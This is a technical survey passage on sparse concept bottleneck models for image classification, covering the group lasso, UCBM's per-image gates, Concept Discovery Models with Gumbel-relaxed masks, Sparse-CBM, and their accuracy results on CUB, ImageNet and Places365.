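Suppose a model distinguishes bronzed cowbirds from shiny cowbirds only by the concept "red eye", and all weights are 1. For a photograph of a bronzed cowbird, it assigns a probability of 0.6 to bronzed and 0.4 to shiny. The slope of the loss is −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 for a concept that both species share, but −0.4 for "red eye", which only the bronzed cowbird uses. Training therefore raises the "red eye" score even if the bird has its back to the camera, and the model may do this most easily by responding to something else about the species.

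Training thus puts the most pressure on the meaning of the concept that matters most for telling the two birds apart. Norrenbrock and colleagues identified this problem in unnamed features. In an example with typical activations, the slope for the distinguishing feature was about 4,000 times as large as for the shared ones. CHiQPM's second loss counteracts this problem by encouraging all five features of the true class to be more active than the other features. On CUB, this raised a measure of how well features match human attributes from 3.0 to 3.8 and left accuracy at 85.3%, so some of the drift is avoidable.

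With named concepts, one could also keep the concept labels in the loss during retraining, as Koh and colleagues did when training concepts and classes together. The labels would keep the "red eye" score correlated with red eyes, but the score could still leak information about the species, as in other jointly trained models.

High accuracy after retraining would not show that the concept names still describe the features, since the SLDD-Model reaches 84.0% on CUB with 50 features that never had names. A proper test would compare the concept scores with human labels before and after retraining. It would also repeat the procedure with random concept names, as De Santis and colleagues did with VLG-CBM.

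## UCBM: penalties that remove whole concepts

QPM limits a model to 50 features in total as well as five per class. Most concept bottleneck models limit only the number per class, so the total can still be in the thousands. In *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025) counted a concept as active for an image if its score was nonzero and it had a nonzero weight for at least one class. For VLG-CBM at NEC 5, an average of 3,019 of the 4,300 concepts were active for each ImageNet image. For the label-free model, the average was 4,238 of 4,521.

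If each ImageNet class used five of VLG-CBM's concepts chosen at random, about 2,960 concepts would be in use, so the elastic net shows no tendency to make classes share concepts. On CUB, 662 of 671 concepts were active, while random choice would give about 520. CUB species therefore share concepts even less than they would by chance, probably because a language model wrote VLG-CBM's concepts separately for each class.

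### The group lasso

To remove a concept from the whole model, a penalty has to bring its weights for all classes to zero together. The group lasso does this by penalizing the length of each concept's column of $W$, written $w_j$:

$$\lambda\sum_j \|w_j\|_2 = \lambda\sum_j\sqrt{\sum_c W_{cj}^2}$$

According to the documentation of grpreg, an R package for such penalties, the idea comes from a 2006 paper by Yuan and Lin. Because of the square root, the penalty rises at the constant rate $\lambda$ as a column moves away from zero in any direction, just as the L1 penalty does for a single weight. Without the square root, this would be the ordinary L2 penalty, whose slope goes to zero as the weights do.

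The proximal step follows from this. Let $v$ be the column after the gradient step, and let the threshold $t = \gamma\lambda$ be the step size times the penalty strength. The new column is the $w$ that minimizes

$$t\,\|w\|_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\|w-v\|_2^2.$$

If the minimum lies at a nonzero $w$, the slope there is zero:

$$w - v + t\,\frac{w}{\|w\|_2} = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad v = \left(1+\frac{t}{\|w\|_2}\right)w.$$

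The new column therefore points in the same direction as $v$, and comparing lengths gives $\|w\|_2 = \|v\|_2 - t$. This is impossible if $v$ is no longer than $t$, and in that case the minimum is at zero. One formula covers both cases:

$$\operatorname{prox}(v) = \max\left(0,\; 1-\frac{t}{\|v\|_2}\right)v.$$

Take a concept with weights of 0.3 and 0.4 for two classes, which form a column of length 0.5:

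| Proximal step | Threshold | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| Group lasso | 0.2 | (0.18, 0.24) |
| Group lasso | 0.35 | (0.09, 0.12) |
| Group lasso | 0.6 | (0, 0) |
| Elementwise L1 | 0.35 | (0, 0.05) |

A threshold of 0.2 is 40% of the column's length, so both weights shrink by 40%. A threshold above 0.5 removes the concept from both classes. Elementwise L1 removes it from only one class, so the model still depends on it.

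Compared with L1, the group lasso favours concepts that many classes can share. Suppose one concept has a weight of 0.9 for a single class, and another has a weight of 0.3 for each of nine classes. The L1 penalty is 0.9 for the first concept and 2.7 for the second, while the group lasso penalty is 0.9 for both.

The drawback is that a surviving concept normally has a nonzero weight for every class. A model with 50 concepts would therefore have an NEC of 50, and could reach NEC 5 only by keeping five concepts in total, like LM4CV. Simon, Friedman and Hastie (2013), in *A Blockwise Descent Algorithm for Group-penalized Multiresponse and Multinomial Regression*, also prove that each concept's weights sum to zero across the classes. Adding the same number to all of a concept's weights raises every class score equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the penalty alone determines which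 of these equivalent sets of weights the solver returns.

For example, suppose that "a red head" matters only for the first of three classes. The weights (0.9, 0, 0) and (0.6, −0.3, −0.3) give identical probabilities. Their L1 penalties are 0.9 and 1.2, so L1 favors the first. Their lengths are 0.90 and 0.73, so the group lasso favors the second, and a red head then appears in the explanations of the other two classes as evidence against them.

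A combined penalty can limit both the total number of concepts and the number per class. The Python package group-lasso applies the elementwise step first, then the group step. In the example, an L1 threshold of 0.35 gives (0, 0.05), and a group threshold of 0.02 then gives (0, 0.03). A group threshold of 0.05 or more would remove the concept completely.

### Software but hardly any results

Existing software can fit a final layer with the group lasso. Hastie (2012), in *Glmnet_1.8 uploaded to CRAN*, announced a grouped option for glmnet, which updates all of a feature's weights together. He left it off by default because it was about ten times slower than the ungrouped version. By the following year, Simon and colleagues had narrowed the gap. With 200 examples, 10,000 features and 10 classes, a path of 100 penalty strengths took 12.1 seconds with groups and 9.3 without. These problems are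 tiny compared with ImageNet, but the GLM-SAGA package also has a grouped option. According to its PyPI page, the option is off by default and treats all the weights of one feature as a group.

There seem to be no published accuracy figures for a group-penalized final layer on concept scores. Oikarinen and colleagues, Srivastava and colleagues, Benou and Riklin Raviv and, in 2026, De Santis and colleagues all penalize each weight separately. *DCBM* (2024), whose concepts are cluster centres in image-embedding space, uses plain L1. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) uses a group lasso, but at an earlier step, to find which group of learned features encodes each concept.

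The closest evidence comes from the SLDD-Model's group selection of 50 unnamed features. Before retraining, this selection lowered the accuracy of a five-weight layer by 2.3 points on CUB and 17.4 points on ImageNet. Fifty frozen features are evidently too few for ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Selecting several hundred named concepts might reduce accuracy much less, but this has not been tested.

Simon and colleagues expect the group lasso to improve accuracy when the classes depend on the same features. But many concepts are useful for only a few classes. "Wedding dress", for example, is irrelevant to nearly all ImageNet classes. The group lasso may therefore be a poor match for large concept lists.

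Another objection is that no penalty on the weights accounts for differences between images. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) points out that L1 switches a concept off for a whole class or for all images, even though it may be relevant to a few of them. In its bird model, some concepts were active for only one photograph of a species.

Schrodi and colleagues also say that removing whole concepts lowers accuracy, citing the fact that their own models did worse with fewer concepts. However, that experiment varied how many concepts the model started with. A group penalty would pick the most useful concepts from a large set, which should lower accuracy less.

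### A gate for each image

Schrodi and colleagues' UCBM keeps all its concepts but switches most of them off for any given image. It finds its concepts by factorizing the backbone's features into nonnegative combinations of shared directions. Each direction is a concept, which people see as a set of image crops and may name afterwards. A concept's score is the normalized cosine similarity between its direction and the image's features.

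A gate then changes the scores before they reach the final layer. The first version of the paper, *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, had only one type of gate:

$$\pi_j(s) = \max(0,\; s_j - o_j)$$

The offset $o_j$ is learned separately for each concept and cannot be negative. With an offset of 0.5, a score of 2.0 becomes 1.5 and a score of 0.3 becomes 0. This is one side of soft-thresholding, applied to scores instead of weights. Training minimizes

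$$\sum_i \text{CE}\big(W\pi(s_i)+b,\; y_i\big) \;+\; \lambda_w R_\alpha(W) \;+\; \lambda_\pi \sum_i R_\alpha\big(\pi(s_i)\big)$$

over the weights, biases and offsets. The first term is the usual classification loss (cross-entropy), computed from the gated scores. The second is the familiar elastic net on the weights, with $\alpha = 0.99$, which limits the concepts per class. The third applies the same penalty to the gate's output and limits the concepts per image.

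Ideally, the third term would be an L0 penalty, which counts the open gates. That count changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't use it. The L1 part of the elastic net, which is the sum of the gate's outputs, has a usable slope. It pushes a concept's offset up for every image in which the gate is open. The offset stops rising when a further increase would add more to the classification loss than it takes off the penalty.

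This substitute measures the size of the outputs rather than the number of active concepts. It penalizes an output of 5 about fifty times as much as one of 0.1, although each represents a single active concept. Raising the offset also lowers the high scores that the classifier needs, much as L1 shrinks the weights it keeps.

The final version of the paper calls this gate ReLU and adds two others. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it exceeds the offset and sets it to zero otherwise. Its penalty is the actual number of open gates, and training uses an artificial slope near the offset. TopK subtracts the offsets and keeps the $k$ highest results. It needs no third term because $k$ directly sets how many scores are kept.

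All three gates remove negative scores, so UCBM's explanations contain only concepts that scored above their offsets, without the "NOT" concepts found in the label-free model's explanations. The classifier probably loses little information, because the bias can absorb the constant contribution of an absent concept.

Schrodi and colleagues found that the penalty on the weights made the classifier rely too much on a single concept, so they added dropout after the gate. During training, dropout randomly sets each gated score to zero, with a probability of 0.1 on ImageNet and 0.2 on CUB and Places365. On ImageNet, a class that depends on one concept loses that evidence in 10% of training passes, while a class that depends equally on two loses both in only 1%, so spreading the weight lowers the average loss.

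The gated scores change as the offsets train, so GLM-SAGA can no longer store only residuals. UCBM instead uses Adam for 20 passes over the data. Adam has no proximal step, so it rarely sets a weight to exactly zero. The paper's tables don't include the number of nonzero weights per class, so we don't know UCBM's NEC.

### Accuracy and active concepts

Each cell gives accuracy, followed by the average number of active concepts per image and the number available:

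| Model | ImageNet | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 80.9% | 76.7% | 53.69% |
| Post-hoc | – | 60.10% (112 of 112) | – |
| Label-free | 78.09% (4,238 of 4,521) | 74.38% (212 of 212) | 50.67% (1,820 of 2,008) |
| VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | 78.78% (3,019 of 4,300) | 75.44% (662 of 671) | 51.67% (1,383 of 2,186) |
| UCBM, no gate | 79.80% (3,000 of 3,000) | 75.15% (200 of 200) | 52.41% (1,825 of 1,825) |
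| UCBM, ReLU | 79.07% (48 of 3,000) | 74.61% (61 of 200) | 50.86% (162 of 1,825) |
| UCBM, JumpReLU | 79.49% (43 of 3,000) | 74.57% (62 of 200) | 51.24% (166 of 1,825) |
| UCBM, TopK | 79.32% (42 of 3,000) | 74.96% (64 of 200) | 51.20% (162 of 1,825) |

The backbones for ImageNet and Places365 are more accurate than those in the label-free model's original paper, so the older models score higher here than in earlier tables.

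UCBM with the TopK gate is 1.6 points less accurate than the standard network on ImageNet, 1.7 on CUB and 2.5 on Places365. It beats the earlier concept models on ImageNet, but VLG-CBM is about half a point more accurate on the other two datasets. Some of VLG-CBM's lead on CUB may come from its leaky concept labels.

UCBM's lead on ImageNet comes from its concepts, since the version without a gate is the most accurate of all. The TopK gate lowers accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet, 0.2 on CUB and 1.2 on Places365. Both versions have the elastic net on the weights, so these drops come from per-image sparsity alone. The elastic net's own effect on accuracy is unknown because the comparison includes no dense final layer.

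The gap to the standard network was larger with other ImageNet backbones. UCBM reached 73.23% accuracy with an InceptionV3 that scores 77.29% on its own, and 77.94% with a vision transformer that scores 81.01%. The transformer also needed more active concepts, because accuracy dropped at the original level of sparsity.

### What 42 active concepts means

On ImageNet, the gate reduces the active concepts from 3,000 to 42. Most of the concepts it switches off had contributed little to the predicted class. Schrodi and colleagues also counted how many concepts cover 95% of the absolute contributions to that class, which is NCC restricted to one class. TopK lowered this number from 8.8 to 5.0 on ImageNet, from 5.8 to 5.3 on CUB and from 46.1 to 24.7 on Places365. A reader who looks only at the main concepts would therefore notice a modest improvement on ImageNet and almost none on CUB. The gate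 also sets the contributions of the switched-off concepts to exactly zero, so they cannot affect the decision through many tiny terms.

The count of 3,000 active concepts without a gate may also be partly due to the optimizer. A concept counts as active if even one of its 1,000 weights is nonzero, and Adam tends to leave weights small but nonzero.

The gate does not make the whole model smaller, because it selects different concepts for different images. The paper does not report how many of the 3,000 concepts are active for at least one image, so someone auditing the model may still have to check all of them. When Schrodi and colleagues looked at 100 randomly chosen concepts, 12 seemed to combine several unrelated things.

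The reported counts also changed between versions of the paper, and the paper does not explain why. For the ReLU gate on Places365, the first version gives 51 active concepts per image and the final version gives 162, though both list the same penalty strengths and dropout rate and report 50.86% accuracy. On CUB, the count went from 81 to 61 at the same settings. The accuracies look reliable, but the exact numbers of active concepts seem less certain.

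### Ablations of the gate, penalty and dropout

JumpReLU is 0.4 points more accurate than ReLU on both ImageNet and Places365, with slightly fewer active concepts on ImageNet and slightly more on Places365. Penalizing the number of active concepts therefore seems to work somewhat better than penalizing the size of the outputs, though the two are tied on CUB, where results vary more between training runs. A learned on/off mask, as in Concept Discovery Models, left 1,996 concepts active on ImageNet and reached only 77.42% accuracy.

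Schrodi and colleagues prefer TopK because it is easier to tune. With TopK, only $k$ noticeably changes the number of active concepts, while with the other gates the number also depends on dropout and the weight penalty. With the ReLU gate, a stronger weight penalty even increased the number of active concepts on ImageNet and Places365. This makes sense if the model lowers its offsets to compensate for smaller weights, since a contribution is the product of a weight and a gated score.

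Lowering $k$ reduces accuracy much faster for random concepts than for discovered ones. Lowering NEC had a similar effect on random concept layers.

The evidence for dropout is weaker. A moderate rate often gave the best accuracy, but Schrodi and colleagues found no clear relation across datasets. They also don't report how much the largest concept contributes with and without dropout, so dropout's effect on over-reliance is unmeasured. Even with dropout, a single concept typically covers 90 to 95% of the contributions for classes such as goldfish, harp and umbrella, while golden retrievers and monasteries need about 13 concepts to reach that share. With the ReLU and JumpReLU gates, more dropout also activates more concepts, partly counteracting the gate. The first version of the paper removed the gate and dropout together, so their effects can't be separated there.

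All these gates have only one learned number per concept. *Clarity* uses a learned matrix to compute the gates from the image's embedding, which gives the model more freedom to choose concepts for each image.

### Are the active concepts in the picture?

An active concept should be visible in the image, and UCBM does well on this in a small test. Schrodi and colleagues checked the top five concepts for each of eleven ImageNet photographs shown in their paper. They judged 49 of UCBM's 55 concepts to be visible, compared with 14 for the label-free model and 16 for VLG-CBM. For a photograph of a broom near a lake, VLG-CBM's top five included "mexican food". The gate probably helps because it removes concepts with low scores, which a large weight could otherwise bring into the top five.

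Ten volunteers with a background in machine learning also compared UCBM's explanations with the label-free model's, on 20 images each. They preferred UCBM in about 65 to 70% of cases and the label-free model in about 15%.

Both tests favour UCBM because of how its concepts were named. The researchers described each concept after looking at the image crops that activate it most, so the names fit those crops. The label-free model started with a list of names and learned scores to match them. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of switching concepts off from the benefit of naming them afterwards. Showing the volunteers UCBM with and without its gate would separate the two.

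## Concept Discovery Models: a Bernoulli prior on which concepts each image uses

*Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) describes a Concept Discovery Model (CDM), which switches concepts on and off at random, with probabilities it computes from the image. UCBM, a later model by Schrodi and colleagues, compares each concept's score with a learned offset, so the same image always gets the same concepts.

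A CDM has no trained concept layer. Its concept scores are CLIP's similarities between the image and the concept names. A mask of zeros and ones multiplies these scores before they reach the final layer:

$$\text{class scores} = W(m \odot s), \qquad m_j \in \{0,1\}$$

Here $s$ is the vector of concept scores, $m$ is the mask, and $\odot$ multiplies them entry by entry. No penalty acts on $W$, so the final layer is dense. All the sparsity comes from the mask, which differs from image to image.

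Storing a separate mask for every training image would take a lot of memory and wouldn't help with new images. The model therefore learns a vector $a_j$ for each concept and calculates the probability that the concept is on from the image's CLIP embedding $e$:

$$q_j = \sigma(a_j^\top e), \qquad m_j \sim \text{Bernoulli}(q_j)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, and a Bernoulli variable equals 1 with a given probability and 0 otherwise.

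The mask can only remove concepts. It can drop a concept that CLIP scores highly but that isn't in the image, but Panousis and colleagues point out that it can't restore one that is in the image if CLIP gives it a score of zero.

### The prior and the training objective

Nothing so far makes the model prefer short lists. That preference comes from a prior, which assumes that each concept is on with a small probability $\alpha$, whatever the image. Training minimizes

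$$\sum_i \Big[\text{CE}_i + \beta \sum_j \text{KL}(q_{ij}\,\|\,\alpha)\Big], \qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\alpha) = q\ln\frac{q}{\alpha} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}.$$

$\text{CE}_i$ is the usual classification loss for image $i$, calculated with a sampled mask. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures, in nats, how far the model's probability $q$ is from the prior, and $\beta$ weights this term. Panousis and colleagues print a minus sign before $\beta$, but minimizing the formula as written would push $q$ away from the prior. *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP* (Willi, Mathys and Graber, 2026), which applies the method to a new task, uses a plus sign.

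The table shows the divergence for one concept in one image:

| Probability that the concept is on | Prior 0.01 | Prior 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 2.15 |
| 0.9 | 3.82 | 7.96 |
| 1 | 4.61 | 9.21 |

With a small $\alpha$, the divergence is approximately $q\ln(1/\alpha)$ minus the entropy of a Bernoulli distribution with probability $q$, which is at most 0.69. The total penalty is therefore close to $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times the expected number of concepts used, so it resembles an L0 penalty.

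Suppose that switching a concept on lowers an image's classification loss by $\delta$ on average. If the other probabilities stay fixed, the best value of $q$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} + \frac{\delta}{\beta}.$$

Panousis and colleagues set both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.0001. With these values, a concept that lowers the loss by 0.0005 gets a probability of about 0.01, one that lowers it by 0.001 gets 0.69, and one that lowers it by 0.002 gets more than 0.99. A concept that doesn't lower the loss stays at the prior of 0.0001. In practice, the model can't choose $q$ freely for each image, because all images share the same vector $a_j$.

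### Gradients through a coin flip

The model draws a random mask for each image during training. To draw one entry, it can pick a number $u$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and switch the concept on if

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u} > 0,$$

which happens with probability $q$. Like the count of open gates in UCBM, the outcome changes only in jumps, so gradient descent can't use it.

The relaxation described in *The Concrete Distribution* (2016) replaces this abrupt switch with a steep sigmoid:

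$$\tilde m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\left[\ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right)$$

The mask entry now lies between 0 and 1 and changes smoothly with $q$. The random number $u$ does not depend on any learned weight, so gradients can pass through the formula to $a_j$. Many papers call this the Gumbel trick, because the noise term has the same distribution as the difference between two independent draws from a Gumbel distribution.

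The temperature $T$ controls how close the result is to a real coin flip. Panousis and colleagues use 0.1. For a concept with $q = 0.3$, three draws might look like this:

| Random number $u$ | Coin flip | Relaxed mask | Slope with respect to the log-odds of $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 0.72 | 1 | 0.73 | 1.99 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.00001 |

At this temperature most draws are nearly 0 or 1, as in real use, but only draws near the threshold have much gradient. A higher temperature would spread the gradient over more draws, but it would also train the final layer on intermediate mask values that don't occur in real use.

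The formula in Panousis and colleagues' paper has $\ln q$ where the log-odds should be. Code that used it would switch a concept on with probability $q/(1+q)$, so even a concept with $q = 1$ would be off half the time.

Dropout rates are normally chosen in advance, but *Concrete Dropout* (2017) had already used the same relaxation to learn them by gradient descent. A CDM also lets the rate depend on the image.

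For each test image, a CDM samples an exact zero or one for every concept. Two runs on the same photograph can therefore use different concepts, and a concept with a probability of 0.3 appears in three out of ten explanations on average. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, a later paper by the same researchers, avoids this by switching on every concept with a probability above 0.05. Each photograph then has one explanation, but a concept with a probability of 0.06, which was on in 6% of training passes, is always on at test time.

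### How Bayesian the method is

The equation for the best $q$ resembles Bayes' rule, since it adds the evidence for a concept to its prior log-odds. With $\beta = 1$, the objective would be the evidence lower bound, the standard objective for approximating a Bayesian posterior. A $\beta$ of 0.0001 counts the evidence from each label 10,000 times. Without this extra weight, nearly all concepts would stay off, because a concept would have to lower the loss by about 9.2 to reach a probability of one half, and random guessing among 1,000 classes has a loss of only 6.9.

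The predictions aren't quite Bayesian either. In the model as stated, the label is the only evidence about an image's mask, and a new image has no label, so strict Bayesian prediction would draw the mask from the prior. That would switch on an average of 0.45 concepts per image out of ImageNet's 4,505. A CDM uses $q$ for the mask instead. It also learns a single value for each weight in $W$ and each $a_j$, with no prior on them.

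A CDM is better described as a learned random gate with a penalty for each concept it uses, about 0.0009 per concept at the published settings. Panousis and colleagues say their approach avoids the task-specific thresholds that sparse final layers need. They used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all five datasets, but these settings still determine how much accuracy the model will give up to drop a concept.

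### Accuracy with and without masks

Panousis and colleagues used the label-free model's concept lists with two versions of CLIP, a ResNet-50 and the more accurate ViT-B/16. The table gives accuracy without and with masks, then the average share and number of concepts that were on for an image.

| Dataset | Label-free | ResNet-50, no masks | ResNet-50, masks | Active | ViT-B/16, no masks | ViT-B/16, masks | Active |
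|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.40% | 81.90% | 86.50% | 2.6% (3) | 94.45% | 95.30% | 1.7% (2) |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.13% | 63.40% | 67.60% | 9.3% (77) | 79.00% | 80.50% | 3.4% (28) |
| CUB | 74.31% | 64.70% | 72.26% | 21.3% (45) | 75.10% | 79.50% | 13.4% (28) |
| Places365 | 43.68% | 52.90% | 52.70% | 8.3% (182) | 54.40% | 52.58% | 8.0% (176) |
| ImageNet | 71.95% | 71.20% | 72.20% | 8.5% (384) | 77.90% | 79.30% | 7.0% (314) |

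The CDM and the label-free model share a backbone only in the ResNet-50 columns for the two CIFAR datasets, where the CDM leads by 0.1 and 2.5 points. Masks contribute little to its nine-point lead on Places365, since the version without them does slightly better.

In eight of the ten comparisons, masks raised accuracy while switching off most of the concepts. Sparsity may not be the reason, because masks also let the model learn functions that no linear classifier can. The class scores are a linear function of the image embedding until the masks multiply each concept score by a gate that depends on the same embedding. On CUB with ViT-B/16, whose embedding has 512 numbers, the gates also add about 108,000 weights, compared with 42,200 in the final layer. A fairer baseline would have the same gates but no penalty for using concepts.

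The baseline without masks may also be poorly trained. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that a linear classifier on ViT-B/16's embeddings reaches 79.40% on ImageNet. A dense layer on 4,505 concept scores should be able to match it, but reached only 77.90%. The CDM, at 79.30%, may therefore have recovered accuracy that the baseline would also have reached with better training.

The same researchers later used the class names as concepts, again with ViT-B/16, and the masks lowered accuracy on two of three datasets. Accuracy fell from 80.30% to 78.90% on CUB and from 66.25% to 64.55% on SUN, a collection of 717 types of scene, but rose from 75.22% to 76.55% on ImageNet.

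The best evidence on how much sparsity reduces accuracy comes from an ablation on CUB, because all the models in it have gates. The fourth column is $\beta\ln(1/\alpha)$, the approximate penalty per active concept.

| Learning rate | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Charge | Accuracy | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 80.67% | 23.4% |
| Higher | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 80.00% | 16.1% |
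| Higher | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 79.70% | 14.1% |
| Lower | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 82.23% | 37.7% |
| Lower | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.0035 | 81.40% | 20.9% |
| Lower | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.0076 | 81.07% | 17.6% |

At the lower learning rate, reducing the number of active concepts from about 80 to 37 lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. At the higher rate, accuracy also fell as the share of active concepts decreased.

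The penalty weight $\beta$ does not control the share of active concepts very well. Reducing it tenfold at the higher learning rate should have increased that share, but the share fell slightly. The learning rate seems to matter at least as much, possibly because a gate near zero receives hardly any gradient, so a concept that a high learning rate switches off early may never become active again.

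The low shares also depend on the concepts, since a learned mask of this kind left about two thirds of UCBM's ImageNet concepts active.

### Active concepts and weights per class

The CDM percentages are the share of concepts that are on for one image, and each of those concepts has a weight for every class. They are therefore not directly comparable with the label-free model's share of nonzero weights, which Panousis and colleagues also mention.

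On ImageNet, an explanation of one class score has about 35 terms in the label-free model and 314 in the CDM with ViT-B/16, about nine times as many. But the total number of concepts that affect at least one class score for an image is 314 in the CDM and more than 4,000 in the label-free model. The CDM's NEC is 4,505 because its final layer is dense.

NCC would put both models on the same scale, but that metric came later, and Panousis and colleagues report only the number of active concepts. One of their ImageNet examples has 217. The four concepts with the largest contributions fit the picture, but a reader would have to look at the other 213 to know how much they matter.

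### Masks on image patches

CLIP compares a concept with the whole image, so it may miss a small detail or give "tusks" a high score just because the picture shows an elephant. *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models* adds a second CDM that processes 16 patches of the image separately. The whole-image level uses class names as concepts. The patch level uses attributes of those classes and takes each class's highest score over all patches.

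The whole-image mask also limits the patch masks. An attribute can be on in a patch only if a class name it belongs to is on for the whole image. The table shows accuracy and the active share at the patch level:

| Patch model | CUB | SUN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 39.05% | 37.00% | 49.20% |
| Separate masks | 59.62% (58.0% active) | 42.30% (67.0%) | 58.20% (25.6%) |
| Masks linked to the whole image | 73.20% (29.8%) | 57.10% (28.3%) | 78.45% (15.0%) |

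Linking the two levels makes the patch model both sparser and much more accurate, but it also gives the patch model a lot of information about the class. On ImageNet, each class name comes with its own 20 attributes. If the whole-image mask switches on only "Arctic fox" and a few similar names, the permitted attributes nearly identify the class before any patch is examined.

The same can happen in an ordinary CDM. Training adjusts the gates to predict the class without checking whether a concept is in the image, so the set of active concepts can itself carry class information. Earlier work on leakage looked for extra information in the concept scores, but here it can enter through the mask even if the scores contain none. To test for this, one could replace every active score with 1 and measure how much accuracy remains.

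Human labels suggest that the masks are not a good record of what is visible. For each image, the researchers compared the list of active attributes with the list labelled as present. They used the Jaccard index, which is the number of attributes on both lists divided by the number on at least one, so identical lists score 100%. For single CUB images, the index was 9.5% with an ordinary CDM and 17.6% with the linked model, and on SUN it was 15.7% and 16.8%. The linked model agreed with 81% of individual yes-or-no labels on CUB, but the researchers note that most attributes are absent from any given bird, so a mask that switches off nearly everything also gets a high score.

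Some active concepts are not visible, such as the average life span of 11 to 15 years that the linked model found for the Sussex spaniel, a dog breed. On CUB, the gates turned on patch concepts with middling CLIP similarities more often than those with the highest.

### Sparse-CBM: making the scores sparse

A Gumbel relaxation can also act on the concept scores themselves. In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) pass CLIP's similarities $s$ through a square concept layer $W_c$ to get new scores $h = W_c s$. A dense final layer predicts the class from $h$. They compare three ways of training $W_c$.

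One version minimizes the classification loss plus an L1 penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{K}\|W_c\|_1$, where $K$ is the number of concepts. The penalty encourages zeros in the concept layer's weights, so a new score depends on fewer of the original similarities, but it does not by itself make many of the new scores zero.

The contrastive version follows CLIP's training. Each image in a batch is paired with a matching concept, and the loss falls as the matching pair's score rises relative to the scores of mismatched pairs.

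The version called Sparse-CBM adds Gumbel noise to this contrastive loss. For an image whose matching concept is $k$, half of the loss is the negative logarithm of

$$\frac{\exp\big((\ln h_k + g_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ln h_j + g_j)/T\big)}, \qquad g_j = -\ln(-\ln u_j),$$

and the other half compares images for one concept in the same way. At a low temperature this expression exaggerates differences. Leaving out the noise, scores of 0.3 and 0.2 give shares of 60% and 40% at $T = 1$, but 98% and 2% at $T = 0.1$. Training starts at a high temperature and lowers it, so one concept increasingly dominates. A CDM flips a separate coin for each concept, which allows any number of them to be on, whereas here the concepts compete.

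All the models in the table use CLIP's ViT-L/14:

| Training of the concept layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel (Sparse-CBM) | 91.17% | 74.88% | 80.02% | 41.34% | 71.61% |
| L1 | 85.11% | 73.24% | 74.91% | 40.87% | 71.02% |
| Contrastive | 84.75% | 68.46% | 67.04% | 40.22% | 70.22% |
| Linear classifier, no concepts | 96.12% | 80.03% | 79.29% | 48.33% | 83.90% |

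The Gumbel version is the most accurate of the three on every dataset and leads the contrastive version by 13 points on CUB. Semenov and colleagues conclude that sparse scores help. Their evidence is indirect, because they plot sparser scores for a few images but never measure how many concepts are active. The noise might help for other reasons, such as reducing overfitting. Forcing the model to choose exactly one concept during training lowered accuracy, so more sparsity was not always better.

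Sparse-CBM is also 12 points below a linear classifier on ImageNet. A CDM with the smaller ViT-B/16 beats it on four of the five datasets and is half a point behind on CUB. The concept lists differ, but Sparse-CBM's square concept layer may be part of the problem. Each new score mixes many of the original similarities, and no loss keeps it matched to the concept it is named after. In the L1 version, the class labels train the concept layer directly, which can make the scores drift from their named concepts. Retraining the features under a fixed sparse layer can have the same effect.

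Semenov and colleagues did not test a sparse final layer on top of these scores, so their results don't show whether sparse scores and sparse weights work well together.

### An independent test on synthetic images

Willi and colleagues used CDMs to tell real photographs from AI-generated images. Their work is a useful test of the method because they did not develop it and had no stake in its accuracy. Their model has only one class score, for "synthetic", so the number of active concepts is also the number of terms in the explanation.

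They tried two vocabularies. One has 168 pairs of opposites from photography, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail", and the score measures which side of the pair an image is closer to. The other, TextSpan, is a general list of 3,498 descriptions. One of their datasets, SynthCLIC, pairs real photographs with images that four recent generators made from descriptions of those photographs. CNNSpot contains mostly older generated images, and SynthBuster+ contains images from a mixture of text-to-image generators.

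They report average precision for each generator and then take the mean. It is 1 when every synthetic image scores higher than every real one. On SynthCLIC's test images, guessing would give about 0.5. The table shows results for training and testing on the same dataset:

| Dataset | Linear classifier | CDM, 168 opposites | CDM, TextSpan |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SynthBuster+ | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
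| SynthCLIC | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Vocabulary hardly matters on the two easier datasets and changes the result by 0.03 on SynthCLIC, so a list twenty times longer gives only a small advantage. Neither vocabulary helps with unfamiliar generators. A CDM trained on SynthCLIC scores 0.47 or 0.40 on CNNSpot, depending on the vocabulary, and the linear classifier scores 0.42.

The CDM's gap on SynthCLIC probably comes largely from the concepts. Willi and colleagues also trained linear classifiers without masks and measured the chance that each would score a random synthetic image higher than a random real one. That chance was 0.921 with CLIP's full internal features, 0.893 with the embedding that CLIP shares between images and text, and 0.834 with only the 168 concept scores, almost nine points below the full features.

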